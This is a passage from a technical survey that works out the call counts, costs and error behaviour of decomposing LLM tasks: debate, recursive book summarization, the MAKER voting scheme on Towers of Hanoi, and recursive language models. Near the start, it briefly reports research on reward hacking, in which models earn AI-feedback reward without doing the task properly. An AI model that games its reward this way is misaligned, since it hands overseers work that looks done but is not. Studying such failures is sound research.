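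Simpler debates have done better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and another criticized it. This raised a weaker judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and tasks, and didn't help in the other two. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat having a single model argue its case, but only if the judge was capable enough. For example, debate helped when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. These results don't show how large a tree a judge can reliably check by following one path.

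*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when AI feedback supplies the reward, training with debate makes models less likely to earn it without doing the task properly. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps human judges fix their mistakes and doesn't do the same for weaker AI judges. If this holds more widely, developers can't reduce the human labor in debate simply by having a weaker, cheaper model judge.

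## Summarizing whole books from their parts

Amplification and debate both avoid working through a full decomposition tree, but for some tasks the full tree is small enough to run. Summarizing a book is the best-measured example. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to summarize entire novels by running the full tree.

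GPT-3 couldn't read a novel in a single call because its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, was 2,048 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 English words make about 130 to 140 tokens. The books used for training had more than 100,000 words on average, so the system had to split them.

### About 224 calls per book

A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into a new text, which the model summarizes in at most 192 tokens. At higher levels, the program joins up to eight summaries at a time, and the model summarizes each group in at most 384 tokens. The process ends when one summary covers the whole book.

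The average book had about 200 leaves, with about 20 summaries directly above them. Wu and colleagues don't count the calls above that level, but combining 20 summaries in groups of up to eight takes three more calls, and a final call combines the three results. That makes 200 + 20 + 3 + 1 = 224 calls at a depth of 3, the usual depth in their experiments. The table applies the same rules to texts of other lengths, with ten summaries per group at the first level and up to eight above it.

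| Length in tokens | Leaves | All calls | Depth | Calls per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 120,000 | 200 | 224 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 million | 2,000 | 2,230 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 12 million | 20,000 | 22,287 | 5 | 1.9 |

As in the halving recurrence, the number of calls grows in proportion to length. A text ten times as long needs about ten times as many calls but only one more level.

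Leaves account for 89% of the calls for an average book. They also process most of the text, since the higher levels process at most about 31,000 tokens of summaries, versus the book's 120,000. As Wu and colleagues point out, distilling the tree into one model that goes straight from book to summary would therefore save little computation. That model would still have to process the whole book, whereas in some of the earlier toy problems a trained model could skip nearly all the work in the tree.

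The calls are only partly isolated, because each one also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit in the window. These help the model make sense of a passage from the middle of the book. If they fill the window every time, the 224 calls process up to 459,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of the book. Because each leaf needs the summaries before it, the model has to summarize the leaves in order. The longest path therefore contains 203 of the 224 calls, and running the tree in parallel saves hardly any time.

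### Twice the labor of a single reader

To test the system, Wu and colleagues paid workers to read and summarize 40 popular books from 2020. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour. For a single leaf, workers read the passage in 2.5 minutes and wrote the summary in 4 minutes. Writing a summary of other summaries generally took 10 to 15 minutes.

Nobody filled an entire tree by hand, but these times allow an estimate. At 6.5 minutes each, 200 leaves take 21.7 hours. The other 24 summaries take 4 to 6 hours, for a total of about 26 to 28 hours. The overhead factor relative to the single reader is therefore about 2.

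The estimate assumes that the 40 test books were as long as the average book with 200 leaves, but they were probably longer. Reading 200 passages at 2.5 minutes each takes 8.3 hours, well under 12 hours. A book that takes 12 hours to read at the same pace has 288 leaves, and its tree takes 37 to 40 hours of labor, so the overhead factor is close to 3. Workers might also need extra time to read the earlier summaries.

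Both figures are low compared with the 6 to 50 estimated for Ought's reading-comprehension questions. One reason is that a program does the splitting, so nobody spends time deciding what to ask. Another is that most of the work is reading, even for a single reader, and reading is easy to divide among many people. Most of the overhead comes from writing, because the workers at the leaves spend more than 13 hours writing summaries of single passages, while a single reader writes only the final summary.

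The paper also says that reading and summarizing a whole book takes a worker over 50 times as long as one task in the tree (13 hours compared with 15 minutes). This ratio applies to producing one training label, not to summarizing a whole book with the tree. During training, the system picks one task from the tree, and existing models do all the tasks below it. A person then either writes a summary for that task or compares model-written summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that workers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 such labels.

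People also didn't have to label tasks from every part of the tree. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that joins them, did about as well on full books as one trained on the whole tree. If this holds generally, the human labor needed for training doesn't have to grow with the length of the book. But the comparison may make the smaller training set look better than it is, because training on the higher levels went badly for reasons that Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain. The last model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

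### A new tree for every question

A general summary leaves out most of the book, so it can't answer most questions about it. Wu and colleagues tried adding a question to every call in the tree, with an instruction to answer it or else to summarize whatever was relevant. In a sample of 100 questions, they judged that 29 were correctly answerable from the resulting summaries, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. (Both numbers are probably too low, because many of the questions seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied.)

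However, the system has to rerun the entire tree for each question, so thirty questions about an average book take 30 × 224 = 6,720 calls. Building one general tree and answering each question from its summaries with one more call takes 224 + 30 = 254. Tailoring the tree to each question therefore took about 26 times as many calls to get about three times as many answers.

This matters for factored cognition more broadly, because many workers in a large decomposition tree might each have a different question about the same text. The total work then grows with the length of the text multiplied by the number of questions.

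Searching the text can take less computation. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which tests summaries of a particular aspect of a story, includes methods that build a searchable database of the text and retrieve the passages relevant to each aspect. Answering each question then requires only a few passages instead of the whole book. But retrieval can miss evidence spread thinly over many chapters, and the summarization tree also handles such evidence badly.

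### Errors that build up on the way to the root

Although summarizing a book took a modest number of calls, the best model's summaries were significantly worse on average than human-written ones. Workers gave slightly over 5% of the model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and over 15% a score of 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores. The model's summaries often read like lists of events and mixed up the characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

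Summaries of full books also scored much lower than the individual tasks in the tree. A mistake in one summary became part of the input to the next, and people judged each summary only against its own input. A summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could still get a good rating, so training did little to correct such mistakes.

Some mistakes start at the leaves because 600 tokens contain too little context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model's summary describes a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance. The summary of the whole book can also be wrong even when every leaf summary is accurate. If a novel shows growing resentment through dozens of small details, each may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, so the workers above never learn of the resentment. Similarly,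 the summary of a passage in a mystery may omit a detail whose importance becomes clear only two hundred pages later.

Wu and colleagues wanted to let people and models consult the original text at the higher levels, but GPT-3's context window was too small. This would also have meant more reading. If every call reread all the text that its summary covers, each level would require reading the whole book, so a tree of depth 3 would need four readings. The amount of reading would grow with the book's length times the logarithm of that length, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

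### Fewer leaves with longer context windows

Many current models don't need a tree for this task. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarize 150 novels averaging 147,173 tokens. When the researchers supplied the text, each novel fit into one prompt. Under the 2021 rules, a novel of average length would take about 275 calls, and the longest, at 488,101 tokens, about 910.

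Systems that still split books can use much larger pieces than GPT-3 could. The next table shows how this affects the number of calls under the same grouping rules.

| Tokens per leaf | Calls for a 120,000-token book | Calls for a 1.2-million-token archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 224 | 2,230 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 654 |
| 8,000 | 18 | 168 |
| 32,000 | 5 | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 3 |

Longer windows reduce the number of calls per page, but the total number of calls still grows in proportion to length once a text no longer fits in the window. Each longer call also requires more computation. In a standard transformer, part of the computation compares every token with every other, so that part grows with the square of the input length. Reading 120,000 tokens at once involves 200 times as many of these comparisons as reading them in 200 separate passages of equal length. The fall from 224 calls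 to one therefore overstates how much computation the longer window saves.

### Whether splitting still improves the summary

Splitting a book might give a better summary even if the whole book fits into one prompt. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, distinguish three ways to lose quality. Splitting can separate facts that belong together, a long input can confuse the model, and the final step can combine the partial results badly. They prove that splitting gives better results for long enough texts if confusion grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per piece stays bounded. The proof doesn't specify the length required, which depends on the model.

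In their experiments with 2024 models on inputs of 128,000 tokens, splitting the input produced better summaries than a single pass. The best piece size was 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, depending on the model, which means 9 to 33 calls, including one to combine the results. Splitting did badly at identifying characters in dialogue, because the clues were too widely scattered.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared the two approaches on 194 recent books, using pieces of 8,000 tokens. They scored each summary by how well its individual facts matched those in an expert's summary. With the larger of their two Llama 3.1 models, a single pass scored 35.2 and a tree scored 42.2. Adding key sentences from the book at each merging step raised the tree's score to 45.6.

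This comparison favors the tree, because the books averaged 133,246 tokens and the model's window held only 128,000, so the single pass left out the end of many books. Splitting also didn't clearly make the summaries more accurate. When Ou and Lapata checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand, 60.0% were correct for the single pass, 59.1% for the plain tree, and 72.7% for the tree with the added sentences. One book is very little evidence, but the result suggests that giving the higher levels access to the original text helps, as Wu and colleagues had hoped.

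*BooookScore* (2023) found that merging summaries in a tree gives more coherent results than updating one running summary piece by piece, but may lose detail. Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, also split the text, but first turn its dialogue into description. They report improvements of up to 30% on BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference summary.

Newer models probably need books to be split less, but they still don't use a whole book evenly. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 famous books, the longest nearly 600,000 tokens, and compared the resulting summaries with ones the same models wrote from memory, given only the title and author. The full text helped on average. But for some books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were judged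 better under several combinations of writing and judging model. In those cases, the writing model evidently gained little from having the full text.

Hicke and colleagues found that most of their models focused too much on endings, and that supplying the full text made this worse. The 2021 system instead tended to focus on earlier material. The strongest models still covered about as much of each book as people do. Wikipedia's plot summaries skipped 22% of chapters. Averaged over prompts with and without the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24% and GPT 5.4 skipped 17%.

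No one seems to have directly compared a tree with a single pass on whole books using 2026 models. One call is probably enough for a rough summary of an ordinary novel. A few dozen calls may still be worthwhile for very long books, or when leaving something out would be a serious problem.

Checking a summary can take more model calls than writing it. Hicke and colleagues gave a model one chapter at a time to find out which chapters each summary covered, because they worried that a full novel would cause the same failures they were studying. The average novel had 32 chapters, so a summary that took one call to write took about 32 calls to match with the text.

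Smaller pieces don't always make checking more reliable. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of novels. Splitting each summary and comparing the pieces with parts of the novel used far fewer tokens than checking against the whole text. But smaller pieces meant more judgments, and under the rule for combining them, a few wrong judgments could make the final verdict wrong. DeepSeek-v3 became steadily more accurate as the pieces grew to three times the smallest size tested. GPT-5.2-chat, which made fewer mistakes on each piece, did best with pieces of intermediate size.

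## A task of over a million steps split into single steps

When every step of a task depends on the one before, a single mistake can ruin everything after it. Splitting such a task into small pieces therefore helps only if nearly every piece is correct. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) calculated how many model calls that reliability requires. Their system, MAKER, completed 1,048,575 moves of a puzzle without an error, using a small language model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

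### Why each extra disk doubles the work

The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this means moving the top 19 to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and then moving the 19 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, as in the one-step-easier recurrence from the discussion of HCH, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. No cleverer split can avoid this growth, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg. Storing answers doesn't help either if someone has to write out every move.

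Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can print all the moves. They chose the puzzle to test how long a model can follow instructions without a mistake, and gave it no tools. They note that leading models can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks in a single attempt (31 or 63 moves), and that the success rate then falls to zero with more disks.

### One move per call

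MAKER runs a chain of workspaces instead of a branching tree, with one move in each:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks.
2. The model replies with the next move and the positions after it.
3. The system discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again.
4. It keeps collecting replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the new positions to the next workspace.

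If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

A worker doesn't need to know how the disks reached their current positions, so the workspace stays the same size from the first move to the last. The notes of Ought's relay players, by contrast, grew until reading them took up most of a turn.

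### How many votes a million moves need

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for voting. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and that particular sequence has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is r^k times that of the original, where r = (1 − p)/p, whatever the value of w. The chance that voting picks the right answer is therefore

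1 / (1 + r^k),

and the chance that it does so for all s moves is (1 + r^k)^(−s), or about e^(−s × r^k) when r^k is small. To keep this chance constant as the task gets longer, s × r^k has to stay constant. So k only has to grow with the logarithm of s.

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, r is 1/999. A model that answered each move once would make about 1,049 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With k = 2, the chance of a perfect run is 35%, and with k = 3 it is 99.9%. Each extra vote in the margin allows a task about 999 times as long, so for a 95% chance of success, a margin of three is enough for up to 51 million moves and four for up to 51 billion.

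The cost follows from how fast the lead grows. Each vote adds one to the right answer's lead with probability p and takes one away with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. Reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. If each call costs c and a fraction v of the replies survive the format and length checks, then

total cost ≈ c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)).

Since k grows with ln s, the total grows with s × ln s. The next table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle for a 95% chance of success, ignoring discarded replies.

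| Error rate per move | Margin k | Votes per move | Total votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 4 in 10 | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

The error rate hardly matters until it gets close to one half, where votes for the right answer barely outnumber the others.

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. The run took a little over three million calls, because the first three votes settled nearly every move. One of the shortest replies was 256 tokens long and few exceeded 750, so the replies came to roughly 0.8 to 2.4 billion tokens. Each dollar charged per million output tokens therefore added $800 to $2,400 to the bill, on top of the cost of the prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini was projected to cost thousands of dollars less than the other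 proprietary models. Calling a reasoning model a million times would have cost more even if it never made a mistake.

Voting makes each move reliable with relatively few extra calls, but it doesn't reduce the number of moves. At the same error rate, a margin of seven would be enough for the 64-disk tower in the legend behind the puzzle, but the moves would take about 1.3 × 10^20 calls. Although the votes on one move can run in parallel, each move normally has to wait for the one before it. If a call took three seconds, 20 disks would take 36 days.

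### Giving each call more than one move

If each call makes m moves, there are fewer pieces to vote on, but long replies rarely match each other exactly. Meyerson and colleagues count a reply as a useful vote only if it is entirely right, which has probability p^m, or if it matches one leading wrong answer, to which they assign probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). These add up to p^(m−1), and all other replies are wasted. There are s/m pieces and each call costs m times as much, so m cancels out everywhere else:

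total cost ≈ c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)).

The cost of wasted replies therefore grows exponentially with m, while the margin k shrinks slightly because fewer pieces have to be right. The table gives the cost per move in single-move calls, again for 20 disks and a 95% chance of success.

| Moves per call | 1 in 1,000 moves wrong | 1 in 100 moves wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
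| 100 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 70,000 |
| 10,000 | 44,000 | 9 × 10^43 |

At the lower error rate, calls of 100 moves are cheaper than single moves because a margin of two is enough. So the formula alone gives a strong reason to avoid very large pieces, but not medium-sized ones. It also leaves out the cost of resending several hundred tokens of instructions with every call, which is another reason to group a few moves together.

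But the formula assumes that a model is as accurate on its hundredth move as on its first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy per step falls as steps accumulate, and that models make more mistakes when their context includes earlier mistakes. Results on the puzzle also suggest that accuracy falls. A model with a constant error rate of 1 in 1,000 would solve the ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) in a single attempt 36% of the time, but the reported success rates reach zero well before ten disks. The best size for a piece probably depends on the model and has to be measured.

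### Mistakes that repeat

Voting corrects random mistakes, but extra votes make things worse when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer to some move has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and under 2% of the time at k = 10.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated mistakes by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves. No move went wrong both times. If the same moves always failed, about ten should have failed twice, so the test rules out that extreme. But it could easily miss a small number of hard moves. If 100 of the million moves had a 20% error rate, they would add only about 2 in 100,000 to the average error rate, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about one of them. With k = 3, those 100 moves would still cut the chance of a perfect run to about 21%.

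The full run contained moves like this. Two wrong votes in a row on the same move were more common than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the system accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding both. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these repeated mistakes, and Meyerson and colleagues think it may be essential for long tasks.

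On a different puzzle, repeated mistakes stopped the method completely. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers must swap sides on a one-dimensional board. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the largest puzzle they tried needs only a few hundred. They also supplied the strategy and asked for one move per call, with voting at k = 3 but without MAKER's checks for suspicious replies.

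Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. It often miscounted a long row of identical checkers and returned a board one checker too short or too long. Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they didn't test it.

The paper's own method, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move many times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they don't, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses the current move by a vote among the moves those plans imply. The table shows success rates and average tokens per solution for GPT-5.2.

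| n | Moves | Success with voting | Success with LEAD | Tokens with voting | Tokens with LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% | 1.0 million | 5.2 million |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% | 1.1 million | 5.4 million |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% | 1.4 million | 7.8 million |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% | 1.6 million | 8.9 million |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% | 2.1 million | 43.5 million |

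Voting nearly always worked at n = 14 and n = 16 and never at n = 15 or n = 17. The outcome therefore depended on whether the puzzle contained a position that this model kept getting wrong, not on the puzzle's length. At n = 17, the model agreed on wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first-stage replies to 70, which brought token use to about 135,000 per move. Other models struggled with largely different positions, so using several models together might fix the problem with fewer tokens.

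These results are also evidence against making pieces as small as possible. A worker that saw only one move couldn't detect that the move caused problems later, and seeing eight moves was sometimes enough to correct it.

### When the model has to find the split

In both puzzles, researchers decided what counted as a step and told the model how to choose one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account from the company whose lab led the work, describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and names planning as the next step in the research. So the million-move run doesn't show whether workers can split open-ended questions into subquestions that are really easier, which is the main worry about such questions. Meyerson and colleagues ask whether some important problems have no suitable split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

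They also tried having the model find the split itself, on multiplication of large numbers. One call proposes two simpler subproblems and a way to combine their answers. The system collects 2k − 1 proposals, and further calls vote for the best. It splits each subproblem the same way, to a fixed depth of five, and also votes on the answers at the bottom and on every combined answer. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every 5-digit by 5-digit problem and reached 95% on 6-digit by 6-digit ones, well above its accuracy without splitting.

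That takes many more calls than following a known plan. With k = 3, a question that splits needs five proposals, five combined answers and at least three votes on each set, or at least 16 calls. A leaf needs at least eight. If every branch reaches depth five, the tree has 31 questions that split and 32 leaves, so one multiplication takes at least 752 calls. Long multiplication is also an easy test, since the model has surely seen the standard way to split it. A worker asked to compare two transit systems has no such method to recall, and the voters have no easy way to tell a good split from a bad one.

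*Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating many model calls, treats splitting as its planner's riskiest operation. The planner splits a task only if the parts are independent or have a clear order, and the system can check each part separately. Otherwise a single worker attempts the whole task and the system checks the result. When the right split isn't clear in advance, the planner can have one part solved first, then revise the rest of the plan.

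## Recursive language models that choose their own subcalls

In the book summaries and the million-move puzzle, researchers decided how to split the task before any model started work. A recursive language model, or RLM, decides how to split its task during the run, so nobody knows in advance how many calls it will make. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) developed the method in *Recursive Language Models* for inputs that don't fit in a model's context window, or that fit but are long enough to make the model's answers worse.

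An RLM keeps its input in a variable inside a Python session instead of putting it into the prompt. The root model gets only a short description of the input, such as its length and its first few lines. It then works in turns:

1. The root model writes code that can search the input, cut it up, and call a model on any part of it.
2. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables.
3. The root model sees the beginning of whatever the code printed, then writes more code or returns an answer.

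A loop in the code can launch a thousand subcalls in one turn, one for each passage. Like a worker in a workspace, each subcall receives only the text that the code passes to it, but the root model can look at any part of the input.

The people running the system set a maximum depth for subcalls. At depth 0, the root model can write code but can't call any model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at higher limits a subcall can open its own Python session and make further subcalls. In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the subcalls.

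### Cost on constant, linear and quadratic tasks

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks in which the required work grows at different rates with input length. BrowseComp-Plus questions depend on a few documents out of 1,000, and CodeQA questions on a few files in a codebase, so the amount of relevant material stays about the same as the input grows. In OOLONG, the model receives a long list of trivia questions and must determine, for example, whether more of them are about places or people. It has to classify nearly every line, so the work grows linearly with the length of the list. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model must find all pairs of users whose questions meet some condition, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users.

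The table gives GPT-5's score out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Task | Work | Input tokens | Single call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQA | Constant | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Constant | 6–11 million | Doesn't fit | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
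| OOLONG | Linear | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Quadratic | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

(At depth 3, BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG have exactly the same average cost and standard deviation in the paper, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

At depth 1, a recursive model costs about three times as much as a single call on the linear task and scores 12 points higher. On the quadratic task, it costs about twice as much as a single call, which gets almost nothing right. On a simpler constant task, finding one phrase hidden in unrelated text, a single call already does well, so subcalls have little to improve.

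BrowseComp-Plus has by far the longest inputs, but an RLM can answer its questions without reading most of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that just feeding the documents to GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question, compared with an average of $0.99 for the depth-1 runs. One run with 8.3 million tokens of documents cost less than eight cents. GPT-5 searched for keywords, found the right article, and used three subcalls to read it and check the answer.

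The quadratic task costs less per question than the linear one, but its input is only a quarter as long, so it costs about three times as much per token of input. Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the input. They report that harder tasks cost more, but that RLM costs stayed within the same order of magnitude as those of direct calls. That would be impossible if cost grew with the square of the length, because from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens (about the most GPT-5 can take in one call), the length grows 32-fold and its square grows 1,024-fold.

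### Comparing all pairs of 1,000 entries

Suppose a list has 1,000 entries and the task is to find every pair in which both entries are about a place. Checking each pair with its own model call would take 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 calls. But whether an entry is about a place doesn't depend on the entry it's paired with, so the root model can have the entries labeled in batches of 50, which takes 20 subcalls, and store the labels. Ordinary code then checks all the pairs of labels in well under a second. With 2,000 entries there are about four times as many pairs, but the labeling takes only 40 subcalls.

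The questions in OOLONG-Pairs all have this form, with conditions that apply to each user separately. The list of answers can grow with the square of the input length, but the number of model calls only has to grow linearly. In one run, the open model Qwen3-Coder classified 787 questions in eight batches. It found 131 users who met the condition, and the code listed all 8,515 pairs of them.

Code saves less when a model has to read entries in pairs, as when looking for contradictions. The model could still divide the 1,000 entries into 20 blocks of 50 and make one call for every pair of blocks. This takes 190 calls, each of which has to find any contradiction among 4,950 pairs of entries. With the same block size, 2,000 entries would take 780 calls. Batching greatly reduces the number of calls, but that number still grows quadratically with the number of entries.

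### Why some runs cost far more than others

According to Zhang and colleagues, the median RLM run cost less than the median direct call, but the average was higher because some runs were much longer. On OOLONG at depth 2, the average was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Costs can't be negative, so these figures mean that at least one of the roughly 50 runs cost over $10.

The number of calls also depends heavily on the model. On one simple task, GPT-5 made around ten subcalls, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 in its correct OOLONG runs, even though its instructions included a warning to keep the number down. In one of these runs, a single step processed 1,000 questions in batches of 30, which should have taken 34 calls but took 382, probably because the code classified questions one at a time whenever a batch failed.

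In the OOLONG-Pairs run described above, Qwen3-Coder had its list of pairs ready at the end of the first step. It then recomputed the list several times with new subcalls, and finally wrote out a wrong answer instead of using the stored results. The run cost $1.12, most of it for work that didn't help.

Training can reduce this waste. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on examples of good splitting in synthetic tasks. Over eight benchmarks, the model averaged 30.5 points with a single direct call, 46.1 as an untrained RLM and 58.5 as a trained one. Runs averaged 87 subcalls before training and 99 after, but the share of runs that made any subcalls rose from 43% to 97%, so the average among those runs fell from about 200 to about 100. Total input tokens fell by more than half.

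In the same experiments, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, averaged 697 subcalls per run before training and scored 15.3, compared with 22.6 for a single call. A model that splits a task badly can make hundreds of times as many calls and get worse answers.

### Whether deeper recursion improves the answers

For GPT-5, deeper recursion clearly helped on only one of the four tasks. Its score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 76.0 at depth 3, while the average cost rose by only six cents. This benchmark has 20 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On the other three tasks, scores at depths 2 and 3 stayed within about four points of those at depth 1. The cost didn't multiply with each level because the depth setting is a maximum, and a model can stop well short of it.

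Increasing the recursion depth from 1 to 2 raised Qwen3-Coder's BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.0 but lowered its OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0, and the average cost went up on all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues blame the model's frequent coding errors, because extra levels give it more chances to make them.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), an independent reproduction using two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found no benefit from a second level of recursion. On the hidden-phrase task, DeepSeek answered 100% of questions correctly in a direct call, 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345, though depth 2 used slightly fewer tokens than depth 1. In one depth-2 run, DeepSeek was asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text and gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

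On OOLONG, DeepSeek went from 0% in a direct call to 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2, while Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0% and 55.0%. DeepSeek's gain at depth 1 is misleading because its direct calls found the answers but gave them in the wrong format. Wang also used shorter inputs than the original experiments, which makes direct calls look better. Each condition had one run of 20 questions, so the difference between DeepSeek's two depths is less than two questions. The reproduction supports the claim that RLMs can hurt performance on easy inputs more strongly than it supports the claim that depth 2 is worse than depth 1.

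Subcalls may not be the main reason that RLMs work. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compares them with a model that makes no subcalls but writes code and revises it when the model seems unsure. On inputs of 131,000 tokens or more, the version without subcalls could be more accurate and faster. GPT-5's results at depth 0 partly support this, since code alone gave most of the improvement on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. On OOLONG, though, code alone did worse than a single call, because keyword searches can't reliably identify what a question is about.

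Depth matters more in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a fixed depth is no more powerful than having one model repeatedly summarize its own context. Recursion without a fixed depth can solve far harder problems. Like the proofs about HCH, this result is about what a system could solve with limited memory, and a solution may still take exponentially many calls.

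The 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues include a case in which depth helps and adds few sessions. The RLM had to solve four tasks in a row, each unlocking the next. The trained model got all four right 55.2% of the time when it worked through them in one session. A hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh RLM lowered this to 47.2%, but training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%. Each session calls at most one other, so the four sessions form a chain of depth 3. A fifth task would add one session instead of multiplying the number of sessions.

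### Setting the number of calls in advance

Some later systems restrict this freedom to make the cost predictable. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) replaces free-form code with a fixed set of operations for splitting, filtering and combining text, so the number of calls depends on the length of the input. If the system halves a text of 131,072 tokens until every piece is under 10,000, it makes 16 calls to process these pieces. This version beat an ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons and was up to 4.1 times as fast. But a fixed plan that reads everything can't save as much as GPT-5 did when it searched 8.3 million tokens and opened one article.

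A budget can cap the number of model calls while still letting the model choose how to use them. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave agents 100 model calls per problem on three reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the task is to reconstruct software. Their agent has a separate controller that reviews what the workers have done, proposes next steps and weighs them against the remaining budget. The controller's own calls count toward the limit. This agent scored 3.6 to 4.2 points higher on average per benchmark than one that had the same workers and budget but chose each step in a single call.

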